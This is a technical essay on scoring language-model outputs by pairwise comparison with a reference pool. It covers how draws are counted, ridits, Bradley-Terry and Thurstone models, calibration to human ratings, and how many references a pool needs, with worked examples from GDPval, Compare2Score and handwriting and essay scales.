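If the generated sample and the reference are equally good, a draw is informative because it places the sample close to that reference in quality. Half a point is a good score for such a draw.

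A draw is less informative when the evaluator is unsure. Suppose the customers' complaints involve consumer law, and the evaluator can't check which of two replies states the law correctly. It may call a draw between a correct reply and a wrong one, and giving each half a point then moves both scores towards the middle. Such draws will be more common for some samples than others, since a reply that only apologises has no legal claims to check. This is the case in which the points rules can disagree about the order. Asking a lawyer to judge about a hundred of the drawn pairs would show how many of them really differ in quality.

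Draws from disagreeing verdicts have a neat connection with Davidson's model. Suppose the evaluator follows the Bradley-Terry model, except that appearing first adds g to a sample's latent quality. The developer shows each pair in both orders and records a draw if each sample wins once. If a sample leads by x and the two verdicts are independent, the chances of two wins, a split and two losses are in the proportions

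eˣ : e^g + e^(−g) : e^(−x).

This is Davidson's model with ν = e^g + e^(−g) and every difference in quality doubled, so the half-point rule is again correct. Without position bias, ν is 2 and two equal samples draw half the time by chance. They draw 53% of the time with g = ½ and 79% with g = 2. Under 3-1-0, a more biased evaluator would therefore give average samples lower scores. The independence assumption may fail if a language model consistently favors the same sample in a pair.

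The 3-1-0 rule also makes a sample's score depend on how the developer combines the results from the two orders. If the developer scores each order separately, a sample that wins one and loses the other gets 3 and 0, an average of 1.5. If the developer first merges the two results into a draw, the sample gets 1. The half-point rule gives ½ either way, so the developer doesn't have to decide which procedure is correct.

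### Counting ties as wins

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses the 1-1-0 rule. It tests models on work such as spreadsheets and presentations from 44 occupations. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a human professional, and the result is a win, tie or loss for the model. The professional's work serves as the reference for each task, like an anchor model's answer.

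The headline figure counts wins and ties together. The last OpenAI announcement to give wins separately was OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), so its results can be recomputed under the other rules:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Losses | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% |
| 1-1-0 score | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
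| 1-½-0 score | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3-1-0 score | 1.10 | 1.71 | 1.94 |

The three models rank in the same order under every rule, but the gaps between them change. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the score rises by 32 percentage points if ties count as wins, 23 if they count as half, and 14 if they count as nothing, so more than half of the 32-point headline improvement came from ties. GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over Thinking grows from 3 points in the headline figure to 7 under the half-point rule.

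Under 1-1-0 scoring, the score that represents parity also depends on how often the two sides tie. GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, but the professionals also matched or beat GPT-5.2 Thinking in 50.2%. With 21.1% ties, parity is at about 61%, not 50%. The model still scored well above parity, so the claim that it had overtaken the professionals on these tasks holds under other scoring rules too.

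OpenAI also published a "no ties" figure of 61.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, without defining it. Leaving out the ties would give 63.1%, while counting each as half a point gives 60.4%. The "no ties" figures for the other two models are also closer to the half-point score.

The label matters when other people repeat the number. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* described GPT-5's 38.8% as the share of times the AI did better than an expert. This overstated GPT-5's wins by only 3.3 points, because it had few ties. The same mistake would overstate GPT-5.2 Thinking's wins by 21 points. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* accurately described the model as "matching or exceeding" professionals in 83.0% of comparisons. Epoch AI avoids the problem by charting wins alone by default and offering wins plus ties as an option.

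Newer results can't be recomputed this way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave only a combined figure for wins and ties. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported Elo ratings from a variant of the benchmark, and the results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* omit GDPval.

The missing detail could affect how the GPT-5.5 models rank. The standard model scored 84.9% and the more expensive Pro version 82.3%, so Pro appears slightly worse. But the Pro version of GPT-5.2 had 7 percentage points fewer ties than the standard one. If the GPT-5.5 models tied as often as their predecessors, Pro would lead by 0.75 to 0.74 when ties count as half a point.

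## What does the average number of points measure?

If the evaluator never makes a mistake, the pool score under the half-point rule is the sample's percentile rank in the pool. For example, a reply that beats 30 of the 50 references, draws with 10 and loses to 10 scores (30 + 5)/50 = 0.70, which puts it at the 70th percentile. This is the midpoint between the share of the pool that is worse than the reply (60%) and the share that is worse or equally good (80%).

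The 1-1-0 rule gives 0.80, the share of the pool that the reply equals or beats. That share is another common definition of a percentile. The 3-1-0 rule gives 2.0 out of 3, which matches neither definition.

The percentile is less certain if some draws only mean that the evaluator couldn't tell which sample was better. The reply about the running club, with 14 wins and 27 draws, scored 0.55. If its wins and losses are right but its draws are unresolved, its true percentile could be anywhere from 28 to 82.

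### Ridits

In 1958 the statistician Irwin Bross proposed the same calculation for data in ordered categories. He called the result a *ridit* because it gives a category's position "relative to an identified distribution", which here would be the pool. *The Assignment of Scores Procedure for Ordinal Categorical Data* defines a category's ridit as the share of the reference group in lower categories plus half the share in the category itself.

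Richard (2020), in *Why Ridits?*, uses Bross's table of 179 car accident injuries as an example. A serious injury has a ridit of (17 + 54 + 60 + 19 + 4.5)/179 = 0.863. The same formula gives the other values:

| Injury | Number | Ridit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 0.047 |
| Minor | 54 | 0.246 |
| Moderate | 60 | 0.564 |
| Severe | 19 | 0.785 |
| Serious | 9 | 0.863 |
| Critical | 6 | 0.905 |
| Fatal | 14 | 0.961 |

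The step from minor to moderate is 0.318, and the step from serious to critical is only 0.042. Most of the accidents in the table caused minor or moderate injuries, so moving between those two categories passes more of the reference group. The larger step doesn't mean that the first pair of injuries differs more in severity. Similarly, a small improvement in a reply can raise its pool score a lot if many references are about as good as the reply.

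Bross counted only half of a category's own members, which makes the average ridit of the reference group exactly ½. Counting all of them, as the 1-1-0 rule does, would raise the average for the accident data to 0.617, and the excess over ½ would depend on how many injuries shared a category.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows where the ½ comes from. Two items drawn at random from the same source are equally likely to beat each other, so each earns ½ a point on average, however often they tie.

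Ridits also change when the reference group changes. *Beyond the Socioeconomic Gradient*, a 2026 paper on inequality in biological ageing, therefore recommends that researchers choose in advance between the current population and a fixed one as the reference group, and report the choice. Only the fixed population keeps the scale the same over time, as a fixed reference pool does for pool scores.

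### The average over a whole batch

The average pool score of all 2,000 replies is a score for the chatbot, and it is closely related to a well-known statistical test. In *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger…*, Mann and Whitney (1947) proposed a test of whether two groups of measurements come from the same distribution. Frank Wilcoxon had published an equivalent test in 1945. The test compares every member of one group with every member of the other, and its statistic, U, is the number of comparisons in which the member of the first group is larger.

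Mann and Whitney assumed continuous measurements, where exact ties have probability zero. Ties are common with ordered categories, and *Longitudinal Extension of the Win Odds for Ordinal Repeated Measurements* gives the usual correction, which adds ½ to U for each tie. U divided by the number of pairs then estimates the chance that a random member of the first group beats a random member of the second, counting a tie as half a win. The result is also the first group's average ridit, as Smithson points out in *The ROC Area Under the Curve or Mean Ridit as an Effect-Size*.

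If the 2,000 replies score 60,000 points in their 100,000 comparisons, counting each draw as half a point, U is 60,000 and the average pool score is 0.6. For a single reply, U is its wins plus half its draws.

If the replies and references came from the same source, U would be 50,000 on average. The entry *U test* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the variance of U in that case as nm(n + m + 1)/12, where n and m are the sizes of the two groups. The average pool score would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. Treating the 100,000 results as independent would give 0.0016, which is far too small because every reply is compared with the same 50 references. If those references happen to be weak, all the scores rise together. An average of 0.56 is therefore only weak evidence that the chatbot is better than whatever produced the references.

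The average also depends only on how often the replies win, not on the margins. Smithson compares two sets of 669 ratings, one for statements worded with "likely" and the other for statements worded with "unlikely", with the second set reversed. The second set has a slightly lower mean (0.657 against 0.668), but its average ridit relative to the first is 0.546, which is above 0.5 and so means that it wins more often than it loses. The difference in means is small enough to be chance, but the example shows that the mean and the average ridit can rank two sets in opposite orders.

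Sood (2026) makes the same point about language models in *From Scores to Signs*. A win rate doesn't show whether a reply won narrowly or by a wide margin. Sood recommends win rates when an evaluator is better at comparing replies than at rating them, but doesn't consider them enough on their own for a safety threshold. A reply could beat 90% of the pool and still give dangerous advice.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

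A real evaluator sometimes prefers the worse of two samples. Suppose that its verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model and that it never declares a draw. The expected pool score, meaning the average over many repetitions of the same comparisons, is

S(θ) = (1/K) Σ σ(θ − rₖ).

Here θ (theta) is the sample's latent quality, K is the number of references, and rₖ is the latent quality of reference k. The function σ (sigma) is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry model, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts a lead of x into a chance of winning. Σ adds up these chances over all K references, and dividing by K gives their average.

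Suppose a pool has five references with qualities −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a sample has quality 1. The sample's quality minus each reference's is 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, so its chances of winning are 0.95, 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, which average 0.67. The next table adds two more pools of five references, one with all qualities equal to 0 and one with all equal to 2.

| Quality of the sample | References from −2 to 2 | All at 0 | All at 2 |
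|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

With a perfect evaluator, the sample of quality 1 would score 0.70, 1 and 0 against the three pools. The evaluator's mistakes move these scores towards 0.5, to 0.67, 0.73 and 0.27, so they are no longer percentiles. In the second pool, the sample is better than every reference but still loses about a quarter of its comparisons.

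The evaluator's mistakes also add information. A perfect evaluator would give samples of quality 1 and 3 the same score of 1 against the second pool. An evaluator that follows the Bradley-Terry model gives them 0.73 and 0.95, because it makes fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is larger. The score then depends on how far the sample's quality is from that of the references, as well as on how many of them it is better than.

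Draws flatten the curve a little. In Davidson's model with ν = 1, a sample that leads a reference by 1 averages 0.66 points under the half-point rule, compared with 0.73 without draws.

The same logistic curve appears in the Rasch model from educational testing, where a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The psychometrician Benjamin Wright traced both models to the same additive structure. Beating a reference is like answering a question correctly, so the pool score is like the share of correct answers on a test. A pool of weak references gives high scores to almost every sample, just as a test of easy questions gives high marks to almost every student.

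Simple averages can closely track the positions in such a model. Smithson found a correlation of 0.996 between the average ridits of the questions in a survey of psychological distress and their difficulties in a Rasch model. But the survey has only five questions, and a high correlation doesn't rule out flattening at the ends of the scale.

### What the curve implies

Equal differences in score do not correspond to equal differences in quality. Improving a sample from quality 0 to 1 raises its score against the spread pool by 0.17, but improving it from 3 to 4 raises it by only 0.05. The second improvement adds 0.03 against the pool at 0 and 0.15 against the pool at 2, because the sample is closer in quality to the references at 2. Under this model, the most a one-unit improvement can add is about 0.245, when all the references are halfway between the old quality and the new one.

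A score of 0.6 means little without a description of the pool. It corresponds to a latent quality of about 0.6 against the spread pool, 0.4 against the pool at 0 and 2.4 against the pool at 2. To convert a score to a latent quality, the developer must estimate the qualities of the references.

The score stops rising altogether once a sample wins every comparison, because it has reached the maximum of 1. Against the five references at 0, there is a 72% chance that samples of quality 3 and 4 both win every comparison, in which case the evaluation can't separate them. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale: against the pool at 2, samples of quality −2 and −1 have expected scores of only 0.02 and 0.05, and both will usually lose every comparison. A developer who wants to find the worst 200 of 2,000 replies will therefore learn little from references that beat nearly all the replies.

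The expected order of the samples is the same for every pool, because a better sample has a better chance against each reference. This holds only if the evaluator's verdicts fit a single scale of quality.

The guarantee doesn't extend to averages over a batch. Suppose half of one chatbot's replies have quality 0 and the other half have quality 4, while all of a second chatbot's replies have quality 1.5. Against the pool at 0, the first chatbot averages 0.74 and the second 0.82. Against the pool at 2, they average 0.50 and 0.38, which reverses the order. Excellent replies score only a little higher than good ones against the weak pool, because good ones already win most of the time. The gap is much larger against the strong pool.

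### Comparing a model with its own output

A developer can also fill the pool with other outputs of the model under evaluation. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of comparison to study whether models could recognise their own better summaries. A model chose one of several generated summaries, and people compared it with another summary by the same generator. Without selection, the win rate is 0.5 on average because both summaries come from the same source, so models of different sizes had the same baseline.

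A chatbot scored against a pool of its own replies averages 0.5, whether it is broken or excellent. If the developer refills the pool with each new version's replies, the average therefore can't show progress. To see an improvement, the developer has to keep the old version's replies as the pool.

With a perfect evaluator and no draws, even the spread of the scores is fixed. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) and *InfAlign* (2024), which both propose methods for training language models, show that an output's percentile among the model's own outputs is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So about 200 of the developer's 2,000 replies would score below 0.1, however good or bad the replies were overall.

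Both methods start from a numerical reward for each output, but the percentile depends only on the order of the rewards. *InfAlign* proves that stretching or squeezing the reward scale doesn't change the percentile as long as the order stays the same. An evaluator that only compares pairs could therefore supply the same percentiles.

The outputs should also answer the same prompt. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) explains that a reward of 5.0 might be excellent on a hard prompt but poor on an easy one, so its method ranks each output among 25 outputs for the same prompt. If the 2,000 replies answered different complaints, the developer would need a separate pool for each complaint.

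The ceiling can be useful in training. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) ranks the N outputs in a group from worst to best and gives each a percentile of (rank − ½)/N. This is the output's half-point pool score against its whole group, including itself, because it beats rank − 1 outputs and draws with itself. In a group of eight, the best output gets 0.94 however large its lead, which stops one outlier reward from dominating training.

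An own-output pool also gives a natural scale for measuring selection. Suppose the developer generates N replies to a complaint, picks the best without error and compares it with a fresh reply from the same chatbot. Each of the N + 1 replies is equally likely to be the best of them all. The fresh one therefore wins with chance 1/(N + 1), and the selected one with chance

N/(N + 1).

The average number of points is also the selected reply's expected percentile. It is 0.8 for the best of four replies, 0.9 for the best of nine and 0.99 for the best of 99, so going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes 90 more replies. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes the selected output as having "n-to-1 chances of winning" and proves that N/(N + 1) is an upper limit.

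Draws lower the best reply's average score. If half of the replies are good, half are bad, and the evaluator calls any two of the same kind a draw, the better of two replies averages 0.625 points, compared with 0.667 without draws.

Saunders and colleagues give a higher limit, 1 − 1/(2N), which is 0.75 for the best of two. This is correct if the opponent is drawn at random from the N candidates. The selected output then has a 1/N chance of facing itself, which counts as a draw, and otherwise wins. A developer who put the candidates in the pool would therefore overstate the benefit of selection.

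The N/(N + 1) formula also assumes that the evaluator scoring the selected reply makes no mistakes. If a chatbot's replies differ by at most 0.1 in latent quality, the best of 99 still has an expected percentile of 0.99. But under the Bradley-Terry model, its expected pool score is at most 0.525, because the evaluator can barely tell the replies apart.

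## How can the points be converted into a calibrated quality scale?

A developer who knows the latent quality of every reference can invert the expected-score curve to find the quality that would produce a sample's points.

### From points to latent quality

The evaluator first compares the references with each other, which takes 1,225 comparisons for a pool of 50. The developer fits the Bradley-Terry model to the results, chooses a zero, such as the average of the references, and gets a latent quality rₖ for each one. These qualities then stay fixed. For each new sample, the developer adds up its points under the half-point rule and looks for the quality θ at which

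observed points = Σ σ(θ − rₖ),

where the sum covers all the sample's comparisons. The right-hand side rises steadily with θ, so no more than one value can fit, and a computer finds it by trial and error.

Suppose the pool has three references, one weak, one medium and one strong, and 100 people compare each pair. The medium reference beats the weak one 73 times, the strong one beats the medium one 73 times, and the strong one beats the weak one 88 times. A 73% win rate means a lead of 1 and an 88% win rate means a lead of 2, so the references lie at −1, 0 and 1. Ten people then compare a new reply with each reference, and it earns 24 of the 30 points.

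| Trial value of θ | Against weak | Against medium | Against strong | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 21.1 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 25.6 |
| 1.5 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 23.6 |
| 1.58 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 6.4 | 24.0 |

The reply's estimated quality is 1.58. With only 30 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.5, so the second decimal means nothing.

If the evaluator declares many draws, the expected points should come from Davidson's model, with its draw parameter ν estimated from the comparisons among the references. The plain Bradley-Terry curve would underestimate the differences in quality. For example, when ν is 1, a sample that leads a reference by 1 averages 0.66 points, which the plain curve would convert into a lead of 0.66.

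The conversion changes the spacing of the samples but not their order, so their rank correlation with human ratings stays the same. For example, samples of quality 3 and 4 differ by 0.05 points when scored against the pool with references from −2 to 2, but by one full unit after conversion.

The spacing affects averages. The chatbot with half its replies at quality 0 and half at 4 outscored the one with all its replies at 1.5 only against the strong pool. If the developer converts each reply's score before averaging, the two chatbots average about 2 and 1.5 against either pool, as long as there are enough comparisons to estimate each reply's quality well.

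### Samples that win or lose every comparison

Near the ends of the scale, a single verdict can change the estimate considerably. Against 50 references at quality 0, a 26th win raises a sample's estimated quality from 0 to 0.08, while a 49th win raises it from 3.18 to 3.89. The 50th win makes the estimate infinite. At any finite quality θ, every reference has some chance of winning, so the expected total is below 50 points, and raising θ always makes a perfect record more probable. For the same reason, a sample that loses every comparison gets an estimate of minus infinity.

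The references can have this problem too. Butler and Whelan cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that the Bradley-Terry estimates are all finite only if, however the competitors are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If an evaluator's comparisons all agree with a single ranking of the references, they fail this condition, because the best reference beats all the others. The model estimates distances from upsets, so without any upsets it can recover only the order. Fitting programs may not report the problem, but according to Butler and Whelan, when a program reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that an estimate doesn't exist.

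A *prior* solves the problem by stating in advance which qualities are plausible. A common choice is a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation τ (tau). The developer then looks for the θ that best balances the record against the prior, which satisfies

observed points − expected points = θ/τ².

In the example with three references, a reply that wins all 30 comparisons now gets a finite estimate of 3.7 if τ is 2. The estimate for the reply with 24 points changes only slightly, from 1.58 to 1.50. But the estimate for the perfect record depends mostly on the prior, and would be 2.6 if τ were 1. Two replies that both win every comparison still get the same estimate, and only stronger references can separate them.

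### Thurstone's model

The best-known system that converts comparisons with references into a score uses an older relative of the Bradley-Terry model. In 1927 Thurstone proposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time somebody judges it. The impressions follow a bell curve around the item's latent quality, and the judge prefers whichever item makes the better impression at that moment. In the simplest version, known as Case V, every item's impressions vary by the same amount and independently of the other items' impressions. If the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions is the unit, then

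P(A beats B) = Φ(a − b),

where Φ (phi) gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve σ in place of Φ. A 73% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 1 in the Bradley-Terry model and 0.62 in Thurstone's. After rescaling to account for this difference in units, the two curves are almost the same for close contests but differ for very uneven ones. With five times the lead that gives a 73% chance, the weaker item wins about once in 150 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and once in 1,000 under Thurstone.

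With the Bradley-Terry model, the developer needs to keep only each sample's total points, but with Thurstone's model, the developer also needs to record which references the sample beat. Those individual results slightly affect the estimate, so two samples with the same pool score can get different estimates.

An early test found that Case V fitted human judgements of handwriting well. Hevner, in *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods*, had 370 students compare all 190 pairs of 20 handwriting specimens. Although the model gives each specimen only a single quality value, it predicted the share of students who preferred each specimen in a pair to within 2.4 percentage points on average. Hevner avoided extreme estimates by leaving out results where at least 97% of the students agreed. However, the students were told to judge only neatness and the uniformity of the slant and letters,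 and a single scale may fit less well when judges choose their own criteria.

### Compare2Score

*Adaptive Image Quality Assessment via Teaching Large Multimodal Model to Compare* (2024) describes Compare2Score, which rates the technical quality of images, such as blur and noise. Its evaluator is a language model that also accepts images, trained on 180,000 image pairs from six collections with human ratings.

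Both images in a pair came from the same collection, because the ratings in different collections don't share a scale. Images from four collections could all have an average rating of 2.3 out of 5 and still differ greatly in quality. The training label depended on the gap between the two average ratings, relative to how much the raters disagreed. A gap of up to one standard deviation counted as "similar", a gap of one to two as "better" or "worse", and a larger gap as "superior" or "inferior".

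To build the reference pool, the team divided the photographs in the KonIQ-10k collection into five intervals by average rating. They chose the photograph in each interval whose raters disagreed least, reasoning that disputed images add noise. The five references had average ratings of 1.09, 2.02, 2.96, 3.21 and 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 5.

To score a new image, the evaluator compares it with each reference. Compare2Score uses the probabilities of all five verdicts, not just the most probable one, and weights them 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 from "inferior" to "superior". If the probabilities are 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 20%, the weighted sum is 0.65. This is the average number of points under WildBench's rule, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

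The results from the ten pairs of references and the new image's five comparisons go into a six-by-six table, the *probability matrix*. Each image's entry against itself is ½. The entry for B against A is one minus the entry for A against B, so the table cannot show a position bias.

Compare2Score then fits Thurstone's model with a prior to the whole table. It re-estimates all six qualities for each new image, so the references' estimated qualities can shift slightly from one image to the next. Holding them fixed would avoid this. The paper's formula for the prior seems to contain a misprint. It subtracts half the sum of the qualities, but the qualities must add up to zero, so the term would have no effect. A standard bell-curve prior would subtract half the sum of their squares.

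The team compared the probabilities with a simple count of verdicts. The Spearman correlations with human ratings on four collections were:

| | LIVE | CSIQ | BID | CLIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted verdicts | 0.888 | 0.875 | 0.778 | 0.816 |
| Probabilities | 0.974 | 0.942 | 0.921 | 0.934 |

Using probabilities also helped five other models on all four collections, but a model that was close to guessing still did poorly. IDEFICS, one of the five, rose only from 0.008 to 0.044 on CSIQ.

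The small pool may explain part of the gain from using probabilities. If each counted verdict is a win, draw or loss, five references allow only 11 different totals, so many images must tie, and probabilities can separate them. A pool of 50 allows 101 totals, so the gain might be smaller.

The choice of references mattered less than the use of probabilities. When the team took the references from a collection of artificially distorted images or one of AI-generated images, no correlation changed by more than 0.013. Using more than one reference per interval increased the running time proportionally without improving the results.

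The appendix compares the chosen references with randomly selected ones. Random selection lowered the correlation on all six collections, by 0.008 (KADID-10k) to 0.038 (BID). The team attributes this to human disagreement about the random images. But the random selection may also have covered the range of quality less evenly, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

These results are dated, since the evaluator was built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Some later systems use comparisons to train the evaluator but not to score images. Their main practical improvement is that a new image no longer has to be compared with every reference. *VQualA 2025 Challenge on Visual Quality Comparison for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) describes two such systems. DeQA-Score learns from the distribution of human ratings for each image.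 VisualQuality-R1 rates each image separately. During its training, Thurstone's model converts the ratings of two images into the probability that one beats the other, and the reward depends on that probability.

Another approach chooses new references for each image. The system in *Enhancing Image Quality Assessment Ability of LMMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) retrieves images with similar content and varied quality, then shows them to the model together with the new image. It computes the score from the probabilities the model gives to five words, from "excellent" to "bad". Similar content may make the images easier to compare, but the scores don't come from comparison with a fixed pool.

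### Matching human ratings

A developer still can't tell from a latent quality of 1.58 whether a reply is good enough to send to a customer. To find out, the developer needs people to rate the references, perhaps from 1 to 5. The developer then fits a curve from latent quality to average human rating and uses it to convert each sample's estimate to a rating. The curve should be *monotone*, meaning it never falls as latent quality rises.

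Suppose the references at −1, 0 and 1 have average ratings of 2.0, 3.2 and 3.8. Joining these points with straight lines converts a quality of 0.5 into a rating of 3.5. The reply at 1.58 is better than the best reference, so its rating is probably above 3.8, but the references don't show how far above.

A single straight line would often fit badly because rating scales have ends. Hevner's students also sorted handwriting specimens into 11 piles from best to worst. When Hevner plotted the pile positions against the qualities from the comparisons, they followed a curve. This was partly because nobody could put a specimen beyond the piles at either end, which distorted the results for the best and worst specimens.

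A monotone curve can't correct the order of the samples, so its usefulness depends on how well the evaluator agrees with people. Zhou and Xu's pool scores for stories had a correlation of 0.389 with human ratings. If this were a Pearson correlation, a story with a pool score two standard deviations above average would have a predicted human rating only 0.8 standard deviations above average. Most predicted ratings would be close to the middle of the scale. The developer should test the curve on rated samples from outside the pool, since it will usually fit the references better than other samples.

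### Calibrated examples in schools

Schools have used calibrated references for more than a century. The psychologist Edward Thorndike published a scale for rating children's handwriting in March 1910. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *A Scale for Measuring the Quality of Handwriting of School Children*, between 23 and 55 judges had sorted the samples into groups they considered equal steps apart in general merit.

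The Foundation's scale, from 1912, measured legibility instead. Ten readers timed themselves on 1,578 samples, and the Foundation chose examples for eight steps, numbered from 20 to 90. A teacher slid a pupil's writing along the printed sheet until it matched an example, then read off the number. The Foundation set the steps by assuming that legibility follows a bell curve, and they were unequal in reading speed. The step from 20 to 30 added 18 words per minute, while the step from 80 to 90 added only 7.

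A scale for English composition soon followed, with examples at 3.7, 4.7, 5.7, 6.7 and 7.7. In *Notes on the Significance and Use of the Hillegas Scale*, Thorndike explained that one unit was the difference that 75% of expert judges would judge correctly. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a lead of about 1.1. Thorndike expected large errors, because even a careful judge would put a composition on the wrong side of an example one unit away a quarter of the time. But he expected practised teachers to make smaller errors with the scale than without it, because it replaced their private standards with a shared one.

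Stephen Humphry and Sandra Heldsinger developed a modern version with *calibrated exemplars*, pieces of pupils' writing with known positions on a scale. In their paper *A Two-Stage Method for Obtaining Reliable Teacher Assessments of Writing* (2020), 23 teachers made 3,532 comparisons among 160 stories by children aged 5 to 12. The comparisons covered 28% of all possible pairs, and each story appeared in about 44 of them. The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model and rescaled the qualities to a mean of 330 and a standard deviation of 80. They then chose 17 stories as exemplars, 20 points apart. On this scale, the better of two neighbouring exemplars would win about 70% of comparisons.

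Other teachers then marked 25 stories by deciding which exemplar each one matched, or which two it fell between. They also had written descriptions of the features typical of each level. The correlation between a teacher's marks and the mean marks of the other teachers averaged 0.90 in one group and 0.93 in another. An earlier study, which used simpler texts and no descriptions, found correlations from 0.897 to 0.984. Marking a story took about 7.4 minutes.

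The teachers still differed in severity when they used the exemplars. Their average marks had a standard deviation of about 15 points, compared with 64 for the stories, and the harshest teachers marked about 30 points below the others. No control group marked the same stories without exemplars, so the study can't show how much the exemplars helped. Humphry and Heldsinger disclose a commercial interest in software for the method.

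Each teacher judges where a text belongs on the scale, whereas a pool score adds up separate wins, draws and losses. The study is therefore better evidence for calibrating references by comparison than for any particular points rule.

### Changing the pool

A developer may need a new pool when the chatbot improves so much that its replies beat every old reference. To keep the old scale, the evaluator compares every old reference with every new one, which takes 2,500 comparisons for two pools of 50. The developer then fits the model to all the comparisons within and between the pools, holding the old references' qualities fixed. This puts the new references on the old scale, so samples compared with them can be scored on that scale too. A quality of 1.5 then means the same with either pool, as long as the evaluator stays the same and its verdicts fit the model.

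*Pairwise comparison scale extension using core linking sets* (2022) tests a similar method on school essays. The researchers had one scale for 162 primary-school essays and another for 111 secondary-school essays. To link them, four experienced markers compared the 82 best primary essays with the 32 weakest secondary ones, making all 2,624 possible comparisons. The researchers then fitted one Bradley-Terry model to the new and earlier comparisons together, and shifted the resulting scale so that the average primary essay kept its old position.

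They chose essays from the overlap between the scales because one-sided results link the scales poorly. If a new reference beats every old one, the comparisons show that it is better but not by how much. In a simulation with randomly chosen links, 32.5% of the comparisons between the two groups involved essays with such one-sided records. The true gap between the group averages was 6.97. The estimates averaged 7.27 with the selected links and 7.44 with random ones, and the estimates from random links varied more than twice as much between runs.

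The researchers also checked the real link by estimating the 32 secondary essays twice, once from comparisons with primary essays and once from comparisons with other secondary essays. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.75, and the researchers would have preferred more than 0.8. But one simulated run, in which the model was exactly right, gave only 0.70, so 0.75 doesn't by itself show that the link failed. A developer can make the same check on new references before retiring the old pool.

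### Changing the evaluator

Linking pools keeps the scale only while the evaluator stays the same, because the unit of latent quality depends on how often the evaluator makes mistakes. Thorndike found that 160 members of an English teachers' conference, who made all their judgements in 40 minutes, placed two of the compositions 2.5 units apart, whereas careful expert judges had placed them 3.0 apart. Thorndike attributed the smaller gap to haste. Hurried judges overlook more differences, so the same two texts seem closer together.

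A more accurate language model would have the opposite effect. If a reply's win rate against a reference rises from 73% to 88%, its lead doubles from 1 to 2, although neither text has changed. If two evaluators differed only in accuracy, the developer could convert all the old qualities with one multiplier. But a new evaluator may also have different preferences, perhaps for shorter replies, and then no single multiplier would work.

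To check whether a new evaluator judges by the same standards as the old one, the developer can rerun the 1,225 comparisons among the references and plot their new qualities against the old ones. A nearly straight line suggests that only the unit and the zero have changed. Wide scatter suggests that the new evaluator judges by different standards, although some scatter comes from chance.

Scoring new samples requires the new reference qualities in either case, because the old ones reflect the old evaluator's judgments. The curve that converts latent quality into human ratings also needs to be refitted. The human ratings remain valid, so nobody has to rate the references again.

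## Which references should be in the pool, and how many?

Calibration can't make up for a badly chosen pool. If every reply beats a reference, comparing the replies with it takes as much work as any other comparison but adds the same point to every score, so it doesn't help distinguish between the replies.

### What one comparison reveals

The usual measure of how much a result reveals about an unknown quantity is its *Fisher information*, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it has a simple form. Suppose a sample wins a comparison with probability p. If its latent quality rises slightly, the logarithm of the probability of a win rises at the rate 1 − p, and that of a loss falls at the rate p. Fisher information is the average square of these rates:

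p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0475 when one side wins 95% of the time, so about five of the lopsided comparisons provide as much information as one even comparison. The next table shows how quickly the information falls as the gap in quality grows.

| Lead of the better side | Chance that it wins | Information | Comparisons equal to one at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
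| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 14 |

A reference that is three units too weak wastes as much effort as one that is three units too strong.

The information from independent comparisons adds up, and the standard error of the estimated quality is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Fifty comparisons at even odds therefore give a standard error of 0.28, while fifty in which one side has a 95% chance of winning give 0.65.

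Draws make the strength of the references matter less. In Davidson's model, the information from a comparison equals the variance of its result, with a draw counted as half a point. With ν = 1, this is 0.167 for an even contest and 0.067 for a lead of 3, so the even contest gives only 2.5 times as much information as the lopsided one.

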